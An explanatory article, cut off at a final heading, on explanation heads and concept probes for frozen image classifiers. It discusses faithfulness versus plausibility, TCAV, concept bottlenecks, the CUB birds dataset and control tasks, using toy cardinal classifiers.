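# Explanation heads on a fixed classifier: concept branches, sentence templates and tests of faithfulness

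## What an explanation head is and how it is attached to a trained classifier

An explanation head is a second output that engineers add to a trained classifier without changing the classifier. The head takes the numbers that the classifier computes on the way to a label and converts them into concepts, which are properties with a human name such as "red crown", and sometimes into a sentence such as "this is a cardinal because it has a red crown". Papers also use the names concept branch, explanation module, wrapper and probe, though not always for the same thing. Most of these papers deal with image classifiers, and many deal with birds.

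### From pixels to a label

A neural-network classifier works in stages. An image $x$ goes in as a grid of pixel values, and a series of layers transforms it, each layer being a fairly simple formula with adjustable numbers, the weights. Near the end the image has become a list of numbers, the hidden features, written $h(x)$. The last layer then computes one raw score per class, the logit. In most image classifiers this last layer is only a weighted sum. *VisionLogic* (2025), a method for explaining vision classifiers, gives the logit of class $c$ in a form equivalent to

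$$F_c(x) = \beta_c + \sum_j W_{cj}\, h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the $j$-th hidden feature, $W_{cj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $c$, and $\beta_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. To get probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, which leaves the order of the classes as it was.

A toy bird classifier shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has just three hidden features, each 0 or 1: $r$ for a red crown, $k$ for a black cheek patch and $b$ for foliage in the background. Call it classifier A, and let its score for "cardinal" be

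$$3r + 0.5k + 2b - 2.5.$$

The only labels are "cardinal" and "not cardinal", so the classifier needs just one score $s$, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into the probability of "cardinal". For an image of a bird with a red crown and a black cheek patch against open sky, $r=1$, $k=1$ and $b=0$. The score is $3 + 0.5 + 0 - 2.5 = 1.0$, the probability is 0.73, and the label is "cardinal". The crown contributes 3 of the 3.5 positive points. Classifier A gives foliage four times the weight of the cheek patch. Foliage is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training photographs without being part of what the label means.

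Classifier A is unrealistic because its hidden features already have names. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras software library, uses a network named Xception that turns a photograph into a 5 by 5 grid of positions with 2,048 features at each. Averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 numbers per image. None of these numbers has a name, and any single one may not correspond to a crown or a beak. An explanation head has to connect them to features that do have names.

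### Freezing the classifier and adding the head

Freezing a layer means marking its weights so that further training doesn't change them. In the Keras example, the programmer freezes all of Xception's roughly 20.9 million weights and adds a new output layer on top to tell cats from dogs. Training then adjusts only the new layer's 2,049 weights.

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which can slightly change the classifier while someone trains a head, even if the other weights stay fixed. These layers rescale features using a running mean and variance, which normally update whenever data passes through in training mode. Keras stops the updates when the programmer freezes such a layer, and the guide treats this as a special case. A simple check is to run the same images through the classifier before and after training the head and confirm that the logits are identical.

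With $h$ fixed, an explanation head is a function $q$ of the hidden features, written $q(h(x))$. For a vocabulary of, say, 100 concepts, $q$ returns 100 scores, each estimating how strongly one concept is present. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation. It splits a model into a part $h$ that produces the features and a part $g$ that turns them into predictions, and defines a concept extractor as a map from the features to a number between 0 and 1.

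The head's only input is $h(x)$, so if two photographs produce the same hidden features, the head must return the same concepts for both, however different they look to a person. Because $h(x)$ never changes for a given image, an engineer can compute it once, store it, and train the head on the stored numbers. This takes much less computation than running the whole network at every pass, but it rules out randomly flipping or rotating the images during training.

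The features can come from layers other than the one just before the logits. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) attach their module to a layer the researcher chooses. They say that layers nearer the prediction carry higher-level concepts and make the prediction easier to reproduce from a few concepts.

### Why leave the classifier alone

An alternative is to build a classifier that uses concepts from the start, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from those predictions alone. According to *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), these models need training images annotated with concepts, which few real datasets have, and they are often less accurate than unrestricted networks.

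A head that sits beside the ordinary output avoids both problems. It cannot lower the classifier's accuracy, because no logit depends on $q$. It also works on a model already in service, which its owner may be unable or unwilling to retrain. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) starts from such a model, a standard classifier trained only on images and class labels, and generates text for it without changing the network. Training a head may still require concept annotations, but they can come from a separate, smaller collection of images.

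### Four designs

The simplest design is a parallel head, which outputs only concept scores. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) describes how to build one by appending a small classifier to a hidden layer, freezing everything up to that layer, and training the small classifier on images that people have marked as showing or not showing the concept. Researchers call this a probe. For the toy image, a parallel head with outputs for crown and cheek patch should return values near 1 for both, while classifier A's score stays at 1.0. The procedure does not use the weights 3 and 0.5, so it leaves open whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier used to reach its output. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give the example of a bird classifier that activates "has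 red plumage" for every cardinal while its prediction depends on the crest.

Qi and colleagues train a module to approximate the original network's logit for one bird species, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The module compresses a layer of 4,096 features into five, then computes a weighted sum of the five. This sum is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the classifier within the explanation, while the classifier still supplies the label. Each feature's contribution is in the units of the logit. For a European goldfinch, the two largest contributions are about 63, from a feature that responds to golden feathers, and 15, from one that responds to a red forehead. People named these features by looking at heatmaps, since the module uses no concept labels. *MACE* (2020) has a similar structure. It attaches to a trained network between the last convolutional layer and the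 first dense layer, extracts concepts for a given class, estimates how relevant each is to the output, and links them back to the dense layer.

Other methods replace the classifier's last layer with a new one that uses concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues collect hidden features for images with and without a concept, fit a linear boundary between the two groups, and take the vector $v_i$ perpendicular to that boundary. The concept score is the projection of the hidden features onto $v_i$, $\langle h(x), v_i\rangle / \lVert v_i\rVert^2$. A new linear layer, trained with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then predicts the class from the concept scores. *ProtoQuant* (2026) also keeps the backbone frozen and replaces the classification head with a module that uses a finite set of learned concepts.

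Accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the last layer is replaced. On a bird-identification task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% accuracy for the original network and 58.8% for the rebuilt one. Adding a term that uses the hidden features directly, bypassing the concepts, raises it to 61.0%. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, which is that the model with the explanation is no longer the model in deployment. Kůr and colleagues in effect agree, since they classify post-hoc concept bottlenecks as models that are explainable by design, not as explanations of a fixed model.

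How much the objection matters depends on which model goes into use. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, took a driving planner, froze all but its final layer, and replaced that layer with a concept classifier followed by a new scoring layer. They trained the new scoring layer to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. In simulation the driving metrics moved by less than 1%, and the researchers then ran the rebuilt planner on a real car on closed courses. In that case the explanation does belong to the model that planned the driving. The objection bites when the old last layer stays in service and the explanation comes from the new one. (The concepts themselves were much shakier than the driving: mean concept accuracy was 54%, with 23% precision.)

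Factorisation keeps both the feature layers and the original last layer, and splits the hidden features between them into parts. Akash and colleagues arrange the features in a matrix $A$, with one row for each image location and one column for each feature, and approximate it as

$$A \approx S W^{\top}.$$

Each column of $S$ records how strongly one concept is present at each location, and the matching column of $W$ holds the corresponding pattern of hidden features. The columns of $S$ have names because a language model first proposes 25 concepts for each class. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, then supplies the values of $S$, so only $W$ has to be fitted. For a new image, $W$ stays fixed and a least-squares fit gives the concept strengths, which makes them a function of $h(x)$ like any other head's output. The researchers can then pass the rebuilt features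 $S W^{\top}$ through the unchanged last layer and check whether the prediction stays the same.

All four designs leave $h$ unchanged. In joint training, the explanation module and the classifier learn together, as in Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, so errors in the explanation also change the layers that compute the hidden features. This may well make the features easier to explain, but it produces a new classifier, and the explanations don't apply to one that was already trained and in use. Qi and colleagues reject a jointly trained rival for the same reason.

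### The CUB birds dataset

Much of this work uses one collection of photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 images of 200 species from the photo site Flickr, with about 60 images for most species. Paid online workers marked the position of 15 body parts in each image and answered questions that yield 312 yes-or-no attributes. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part; belly colour alone has 15 options. The dataset appeals to people who study concept explanations because the species are hard to tell apart (the best 2011 baseline that had to locate the bird's parts got 10.3% right), yet a field guide can describe most of the differences in words.

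*Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (Reed, Akata and colleagues, 2016) added ten single-sentence descriptions of each image, which researchers could use to develop heads that produce text.

Two features of the CUB dataset affect what a head trained on it can show. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some images also appear in ImageNet, on which many networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on CUB test images. Also, Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Rountree and colleagues both use a subset of 112 attributes, and Rountree and colleagues note that these labels belong to whole species, not to individual photographs. A head can therefore score well by recovering the species from $h(x)$ and returning that species' list of attributes, including those of the crown when the crown is out of the frame. Rountree and colleagues' concept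 encoder reaches 99.6% accuracy on the 112 attributes, and some of that accuracy could come from recovering the species in this way.

The written descriptions have a different kind of gap because Reed and colleagues told their workers not to mention the background. The workers were to describe only the bird's appearance, in at least ten words, without naming the species. Their sentences cover the red crown and cheek patch of the toy example but should contain almost nothing about foliage, so a text head trained on them has hardly any examples of how to name the shortcut in classifier A.

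## Describing the input versus explaining the decision

An explanation head's output can be entirely accurate even if it never mentions foliage. If the head reports a red crown and the bird has one, the report is true. But the sentence "this is a cardinal because it has a red crown" also makes a claim about the classifier, which we can't check by looking at the photograph.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

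In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They were writing about language systems, but the definitions apply equally well to image classifiers.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a text generator trained on explanations people wrote, whose output is not guaranteed to be faithful. An example of faithfulness alone would be a printout of 2,048 hidden features, each multiplied by its weight for "cardinal". It would show exactly how the last layer reached its score, but a birdwatcher would learn nothing from it.

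Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell from an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude labels supplied by people, because such labels reflect expectations about what the model should do. By that rule, the 99.6% concept accuracy that Rountree and colleagues report is not evidence of faithfulness, even if it measures bird description well.

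The definition doesn't specify what a "reasoning process" is, and Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the field has no standard account of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) deals with language models that explain their own answers, but its proxy also suits the toy birds. By this measure, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who hears that the crown was the reason should be able to predict what happens when the crown is missing.

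Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will diverge from what the model does on some inputs. Anyone who looks for such an input can expect to find one, which is why so many papers end by showing that some method is unfaithful. They prefer a measure of degree, which could show that a method is faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for another. For the bird against open sky, an explanation that names only the crown covers 86% of the positive points in classifier A's score, which is incomplete but probably good enough for most purposes.

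### Introspection and justification

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation describes how a model determined its output. For a western grebe, a water bird, their example is "filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how the visual evidence is compatible with the output, as in "because it has red eyes". They built a system that gives justifications because they thought these might be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work.

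"Generating Visual Explanations" requires a good explanation to be true of the particular image and to mention what sets the class apart. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" fits a western grebe, but it could also describe a Laysan albatross. The grebe's red eye distinguishes the two. A birdwatcher with a field guide could check both requirements without running the classifier.

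This distinction doesn't quite match the one between faithfulness and plausibility. A justification can be faithful if the classifier happens to give weight to the evidence in the sentence, and an introspective statement can be wrong about the cause, since filter 2 may have had a high activation without affecting the label.

The evidence behind a decision and the evidence in its justification can also differ within one system. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, built a model that answers a question about a picture and then writes a justification. It computes one map of weights over the picture for the answer and another for the justification. For a picture of a skier, the answer map concentrates on the skis and legs, while the justification map covers different evidence. (Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers dispute whether such attention maps are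 themselves faithful.)

### One head, two classifiers

A concept is decodable if someone can read it from the hidden features, and used if changing it changes the output. The case against reading a parallel head as an account of the decision rests on the gap between the two, and has three premises:

1. The hidden features $h(x)$ retain a good deal of information about the input, including properties to which the last layer gives little or no weight.
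2. Engineers train the head $q$ on labels for what each image contains. Training looks for the $q$ with the lowest average error,
$$L(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(q(h(x_i)),\, c_i\big),$$
where $c_i$ lists the concepts that people marked for image $x_i$ and $\ell$ penalises mistakes.
3. No logit and no weight of the last layer appears in $L(q)$. Two classifiers with the same $h$ therefore give every possible head the same error, whatever their last layers do.

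The best head for one classifier is therefore also the best head for the other, even if they reach their labels in different ways. This argument doesn't apply to heads trained on the classifier's output, such as the module Qi and colleagues fit to a logit.

Classifier B makes this concrete. It has the same three hidden features as classifier A and swaps the weights of the crown and the cheek patch:

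$$0.5r + 3k + 2b - 2.5.$$

For the bird with both marks against open sky, B's score is $0.5 + 3 - 2.5 = 1.0$, as in A. The head receives the same $h(x)$ and returns the same two concepts. The difference appears only when one of the marks is missing.

| Image (open sky) | Head's concepts, both classifiers | Probability of "cardinal", A | Probability of "cardinal", B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crown and cheek patch | crown, cheek patch | 0.73 | 0.73 |
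| Cheek patch only | cheek patch | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Crown only | crown | 0.62 | 0.12 |

Without the crown, A no longer labels the bird a cardinal, but B still does. The head is correct in every row. "Because it has a red crown" would let an observer predict A's change of label but would mislead them about B, where the crown supplies only 14% of the positive points. The crown's weight could even be zero. If the cheek patch had a weight of 3.5 and the crown had none, the first image would still get 0.73, and the head would still report the crown even though it had no effect on the label.

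Ordinary accuracy tests may not distinguish A from B either. On any photograph that shows both marks or neither, $r = k$ and both formulas reduce to $3.5r + 2b - 2.5$. The two classifiers would therefore get identical scores on a test set of such photographs.

Real networks show some evidence of the same gap. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* tests whether a phrase that matches an image also supports the prediction. The test nudges the classifier's hidden features toward a better match with the phrase and records whether the logit rises. When the phrase was chosen only because it best matched the image's features, the nudge lowered the logit of a standard ResNet-50 in 39% of cases. The direction of the nudge depends on a learned translation between the classifier's features and CLIP's, so some of that 39% may reflect poor translation.

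### Does training discard what the classifier doesn't need?

In practice, a single training run shapes both $h$ and the last layer, and one might expect training to discard information the task doesn't require. If it did, a head could read from $h$ only what the classifier uses, so an accurate head would be faithful.

Training discards some of the information that is irrelevant to the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes, where the label depended on only one of colour, texture and shape. They then froze each network and fitted a linear layer to read out each property. The two irrelevant properties were harder to read out than from an untrained network, but accuracy stayed above chance.

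Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked at a case where one would expect almost nothing to survive. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and merged the classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a network well past the point where it made no errors on the training images, by which time the last-layer features of images with the same label had nearly collapsed into a single point. The small variation that remained was enough to recover the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about what the same architecture reaches when it trains on all ten labels. A head could therefore tell dogs from airplanes very well by reading features whose last layer has no reason to treat them differently. (The earlier layers may well need to recognise dogs and airplanes separately in order to group them, so the result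 is strongest for the last layer.)

Text models behave similarly. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models on examples that were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Tense could still be read from the features with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that a head on an earlier layer faces a further problem, because the layers above may never use the property it reads.

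The objection is still partly right when two cues predict the label equally well, as the crown and the cheek patch do. When shape and colour both determined the label, Hermann and Lampinen could read colour almost perfectly from one trained network but shape much less well, in some layers less well than before training. So if a reasonably flexible head can't find the cheek patch at all, the classifier probably doesn't use it. But explanation heads rely on the opposite inference, that the classifier uses whatever a head can read, and this doesn't follow. Even the preference for colour is hard to interpret, because colour was also the easiest property to read before training.

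### Does an accurate classifier use the expert's features?

One could also argue that a classifier that identifies cardinals accurately probably relies on the marks listed in field guides, because those marks identify the bird. A head that reports those marks would then usually be close to the truth.

This is a reasonable guess for a weak classifier but seems to get worse as classifiers improve. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, collected maps of the image regions that people consider useful for recognising an object, and compared them with maps of the pixels that most affect a network's decision. In the best-matching network, the two shared about half their variance. The match dropped steeply in more accurate networks, as they came to rely on features such as background textures. The network maps come from an explanation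 method that may itself be unfaithful, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

In *FLEX*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019) covered parts of a cardinal in one photograph and measured the confidence of a network that identifies 84% of CUB birds correctly. The network's confidence in "cardinal" was 0.9583 with the whole bird visible, 0.7742 with the black cheek patch covered and 0.6731 with the crown covered. According to the paper, people distinguish the species by its cheek patch, so an explanation modelled on human descriptions would emphasize the cheek patch even though covering the crown reduced the network's confidence more.

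The difference is smaller than the one between the toy classifiers. Covering the cheek patch lowers the log-odds, the scale on which the toy's scores add up, by about 1.9, and covering the crown lowers them by about 2.4. This suggests that the network used both marks and gave the crown somewhat more weight. A sentence that named only the cheek patch would be incomplete but not false.

Even this modest ranking depends on what covering a region does to a network. Removing the crown in the toy only sets $r$ to 0, but in a photograph something has to fill the gap, and the filling can affect the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of images and found that a ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when they began with the least relevant regions. Many of the new labels were things like "crossword puzzle" and "maze",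 which fit the pattern of black squares better than the object. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested a range of existing fillings, including noise, single colours and local averages, and found none that both removed the information and left an image resembling what the network normally receives. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, notes that a network's apparent focus can also shift as the covering square grows.

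Some of the 0.10 gap between the two covered cardinals could therefore come from the patches. Placing a patch of the same size over plain background would help to show how much. It would not show which property of the crown mattered, because covering the crown removes its colour, its shape and the outline of the head together. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* raises this problem with the example of "snake body" and "scaly texture", which occupy nearly the same pixels. The cardinal experiment is evidence about the crown region of one photograph, so attributing the result to a "red crown" goes slightly beyond the evidence.

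### What if users want a justification?

Most of this does not count against Hendricks and colleagues, because they set out to justify labels, not to show how the network works. Many users may prefer such justifications. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that people affected by an algorithm's decision need reasons that make it acceptable, which an account of how the system reached it may not provide. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown report that their justifications significantly helped people decide whether a prediction was accurate.

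The benefits aren't always large. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart. Unaided participants got 73% right, those who saw a model's label got 79%, and those who also saw its concepts got 82%, which was not significantly better than the label alone. In a companion study on fraudulent emails, concepts helped most when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the concepts got 68% right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. But Bogani and colleagues used models that compute the label from the displayed concepts, so an odd concept was a sign that the label might be wrong. A parallel head's concepts aren't used to compute the label, so the benefit may not carry over.

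An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

So a justification can be useful, as long as nobody presents it as an account of the decision. A parallel head can support "This is a cardinal, and it has the red crown typical of cardinals", which is a claim about the bird, but "The classifier chose cardinal because of the red crown" needs evidence about the classifier. To show where the difference matters, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation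 reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge would have no reason to investigate further.

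## Reading concepts from a classifier's hidden features

The simplest parallel head is a set of linear classifiers, or probes, one for each concept. Their scores can go straight into a sentence, as in ExAID, a system that explains diagnoses of skin lesions. The scores alone give no evidence about whether or how the fixed classifier uses a concept. But each fitted probe also defines a direction in the hidden features, and the derivative of the fixed classifier's output along that direction gives some evidence.

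### Fitting a probe

To build a probe for "red crown", an engineer picks a layer and stores its hidden features for photographs with and without red crowns. The engineer then looks for a list of weights $w$ and a constant $a$ such that

$$q(h(x)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+a)}}$$

is close to 1 for photographs with the crown and close to 0 for the others. For a new photograph, $q$ is the concept score.

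Reading a concept from hidden features doesn't take many images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, sometimes used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a standard ResNet-50, using 50 images with each object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, but this means little because a layer with far more features than there are images can separate almost any two groups. On new images, the probes' average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

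The score also depends on the layer. Kim and colleagues could read colours accurately from every layer they tried, but objects and people were easier to read from the higher layers.

### Concept activation vectors

Yuksekgonul and colleagues rebuild a classifier's last layer from vectors, each perpendicular to a linear boundary. For the probe above, the boundary is $w\cdot h + a = 0$ and the vector is $w$, which points to the side where the concept is present. Kim and colleagues call this vector the concept activation vector, or CAV. Here, $v$ denotes the CAV scaled to length 1.

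*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) lists several ways to find $v$. The original software fits a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary between images with and without the concept as far as possible from both groups. A simpler method takes the average features of the images with the concept and subtracts the average for those without it. The images without the concept are usually a random sample, so each new sample gives a slightly different vector. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples.

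In the toy bird classifier, the features are $(r, k, b)$ for crown, cheek patch and foliage. If the three vary independently in the engineer's photographs, subtracting the averages gives $(1,0,0)$ for the crown and $(0,1,0)$ for the cheek patch. Classifiers A and B share these features, so they get the same vectors.

### TCAV: from a direction to a derivative

Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with CAVs or TCAV, brings in the rest of the classifier. Let $g_c(h)$ be the logit of class $c$ as a function of the hidden features. TCAV moves the features a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $v$ and measures how fast the logit changes:

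$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g_c(h(x)+\epsilon v)-g_c(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_c(h(x))\cdot v.$$

If the last layer is only a weighted sum, the gradient $\nabla g_c$ is the list of weights. This list is $(3, 0.5, 2)$ for classifier A and $(0.5, 3, 2)$ for classifier B, so the derivative distinguishes the two classifiers, which the concept score could not do.

| Vector | Derivative of "cardinal" score, A | Derivative of "cardinal" score, B |
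|---|---|---|
| Crown, $(1,0,0)$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Cheek patch, $(0,1,0)$ | 0.5 | 3 |
| "Crown" fitted on photographs where both marks always occur together, $(0.71,0.71,0)$ | 2.5 | 2.5 |

TCAV then takes the images of the class, $X_c$, and reports the share with a positive derivative:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_c : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

In the toy, this last step discards the difference shown by the derivatives. All the derivatives in the table are positive, so the TCAV score is 1 for both marks in both classifiers. When the layer above is a weighted sum, the derivative is the same for every image, and the score can only be 0 or 1. At earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image, so the share is more informative. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the derivative instead of its sign, which seems necessary for ranking the crown against the cheek patch.

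The derivative also doesn't depend on whether the concept is present. In classifier A it is 3 even for a bird with no crown. A sentence such as "because it has a red crown" therefore needs both a concept score to show that the crown is there and a derivative to show that crowns raise the logit.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different random sample, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test rejected the concept "dotted" for zebras despite its high score. "Striped" passed and was consistently the most important of the textures they compared.

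Collecting more examples may not steady the result. *α-TCAV* points out that the scores can keep varying even as the vectors settle. In the toy example, if the crown's weight were zero, tiny errors in $v$ would decide the sign of the derivative, and the score would jump between 0 and 1 however small those errors became.

The best evidence for TCAV in the original paper comes from a case where Kim and colleagues knew roughly what the classifier used. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each one relied on the image. All four recognised cabs mainly from the image, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance on the image grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score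 for the image. When 50 people were shown heatmaps of influential pixels instead, they identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. However, a caption and a cucumber are much easier to tell apart than two marks on the same bird's head, so the TCAV result may not extend to such fine distinctions.

### When the vector stands for something else

In the last row of the table, every photograph with a red crown also has a black cheek patch, so the fitted vector points halfway between the two, and the derivative is 2.5 for both classifiers. The vector is labelled "crown", but it measures both marks together. More random samples wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the vector would be stable.

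Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much ordinary probes depend on things that accompany the concept. For "horse", they trained a probe in the usual way and collected 50 images without horses that it had mistaken for horse images. They then trained a second probe to recognise those 50 images and tested it on horses. Over all 148 concepts, the second kind of probe reached 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary kind, even though its training images contained no examples of the concept. The vectors of the two kinds of probe were also quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction). For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

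Images that illustrate the ordinary vector for "car" show roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responds to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because it detects sky. Some of the 74% could reflect real similarity, since an animal that looks like a horse shares features with horses. Even so, 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues got better vectors by using outlines of the object and by giving each feature the same weight wherever it appears in the picture.

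They also ran TCAV with their "dog" vectors. Moving along the vector raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated classes, so the vectors captured something about dogs. But in several late layers, dog breeds didn't stand out from other classes. They attribute this to poor vectors, since a concept usually becomes easier to read in later layers.

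In medical imaging, this kind of confusion can make a classifier appear to rely on a shortcut it never learned. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs after removing every image that showed the rim of a microscope lens. They then pasted the lens into test photographs, mostly of melanomas, and used several methods to measure its importance. Although the classifier could not have learned the lens as a shortcut, the linear probe's score for the lens rose as the lens became more strongly correlated with melanoma in the test photographs, and reached 12% of the total importance shared among 18 concepts and classes. Two versions of TCAV also gave the lens substantial scores. One likely reason is that a "lens" vector fitted on such photographs points partly towards melanoma, so moving along it raises the melanoma logit.

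Rane and colleagues' alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains once the others are accounted for. By this measure, the lens explained less than 1%. They found a similar pattern in a network that estimates age from brain scans. After age, employment status had the probe's highest score, and it is easy to predict from age. By ICON's measure, employment status explained none of the variation, and a separate statistical test found no clear sign that the network's estimate depended on it once age was known.

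When two concepts overlap, ICON attributes the shared part to the stronger one, so it could understate a mark that the classifier uses. It also has to be applied to the right layer. In the toy example, it would give the same result for A and B on the hidden features but different results on the logits. If the three features vary independently and equally, the crown accounts for 68% of the variance of A's logit and 2% of B's.

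### Control tasks and the case against them

Researchers studying language models had already found a related problem, which is that a probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that computes a list of features for each word in a sentence. For comparison, they made a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. These assignments are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

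| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. The larger network is much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

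The same idea could test whether a head trained on the CUB birds just recognises the species and looks up its attributes. An engineer could invent a random list of 112 attributes for each species and train the usual head on the invented lists. If accuracy stayed near the 99.6% that Rountree and colleagues report for the real ones, the suspicion would be much stronger. (A different control keeps the labels and randomises the classifier's weights.)

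Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to this way of choosing probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the features and a property, which is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the property. For a concept $C$, any probe gives a lower bound,

$$I(C;h) \ge H(C) - H_q(C\mid h),$$

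where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the features and $H_q(C\mid h)$ is the probe's average loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a weaker one. Pimentel and colleagues add that the ideal solution to a control task is simply a look-up table. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language.

Their argument is a problem for probing in general, because features computed from an input can't contain more information than the input does. If every sentence produces different features, the features contain exactly as much information as the input, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

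For an explanation head, a more practical reason to keep the probe linear is that the classifier's own last layer is a weighted sum of $h(x)$. If only a complicated network can find the crown in those features, the last layer probably can't. A linear probe at least tests for the concept in a form that the last layer could use. Selectivity can't show whether the last layer does use it, since A and B would get identical values.

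### Concepts that are present but unused

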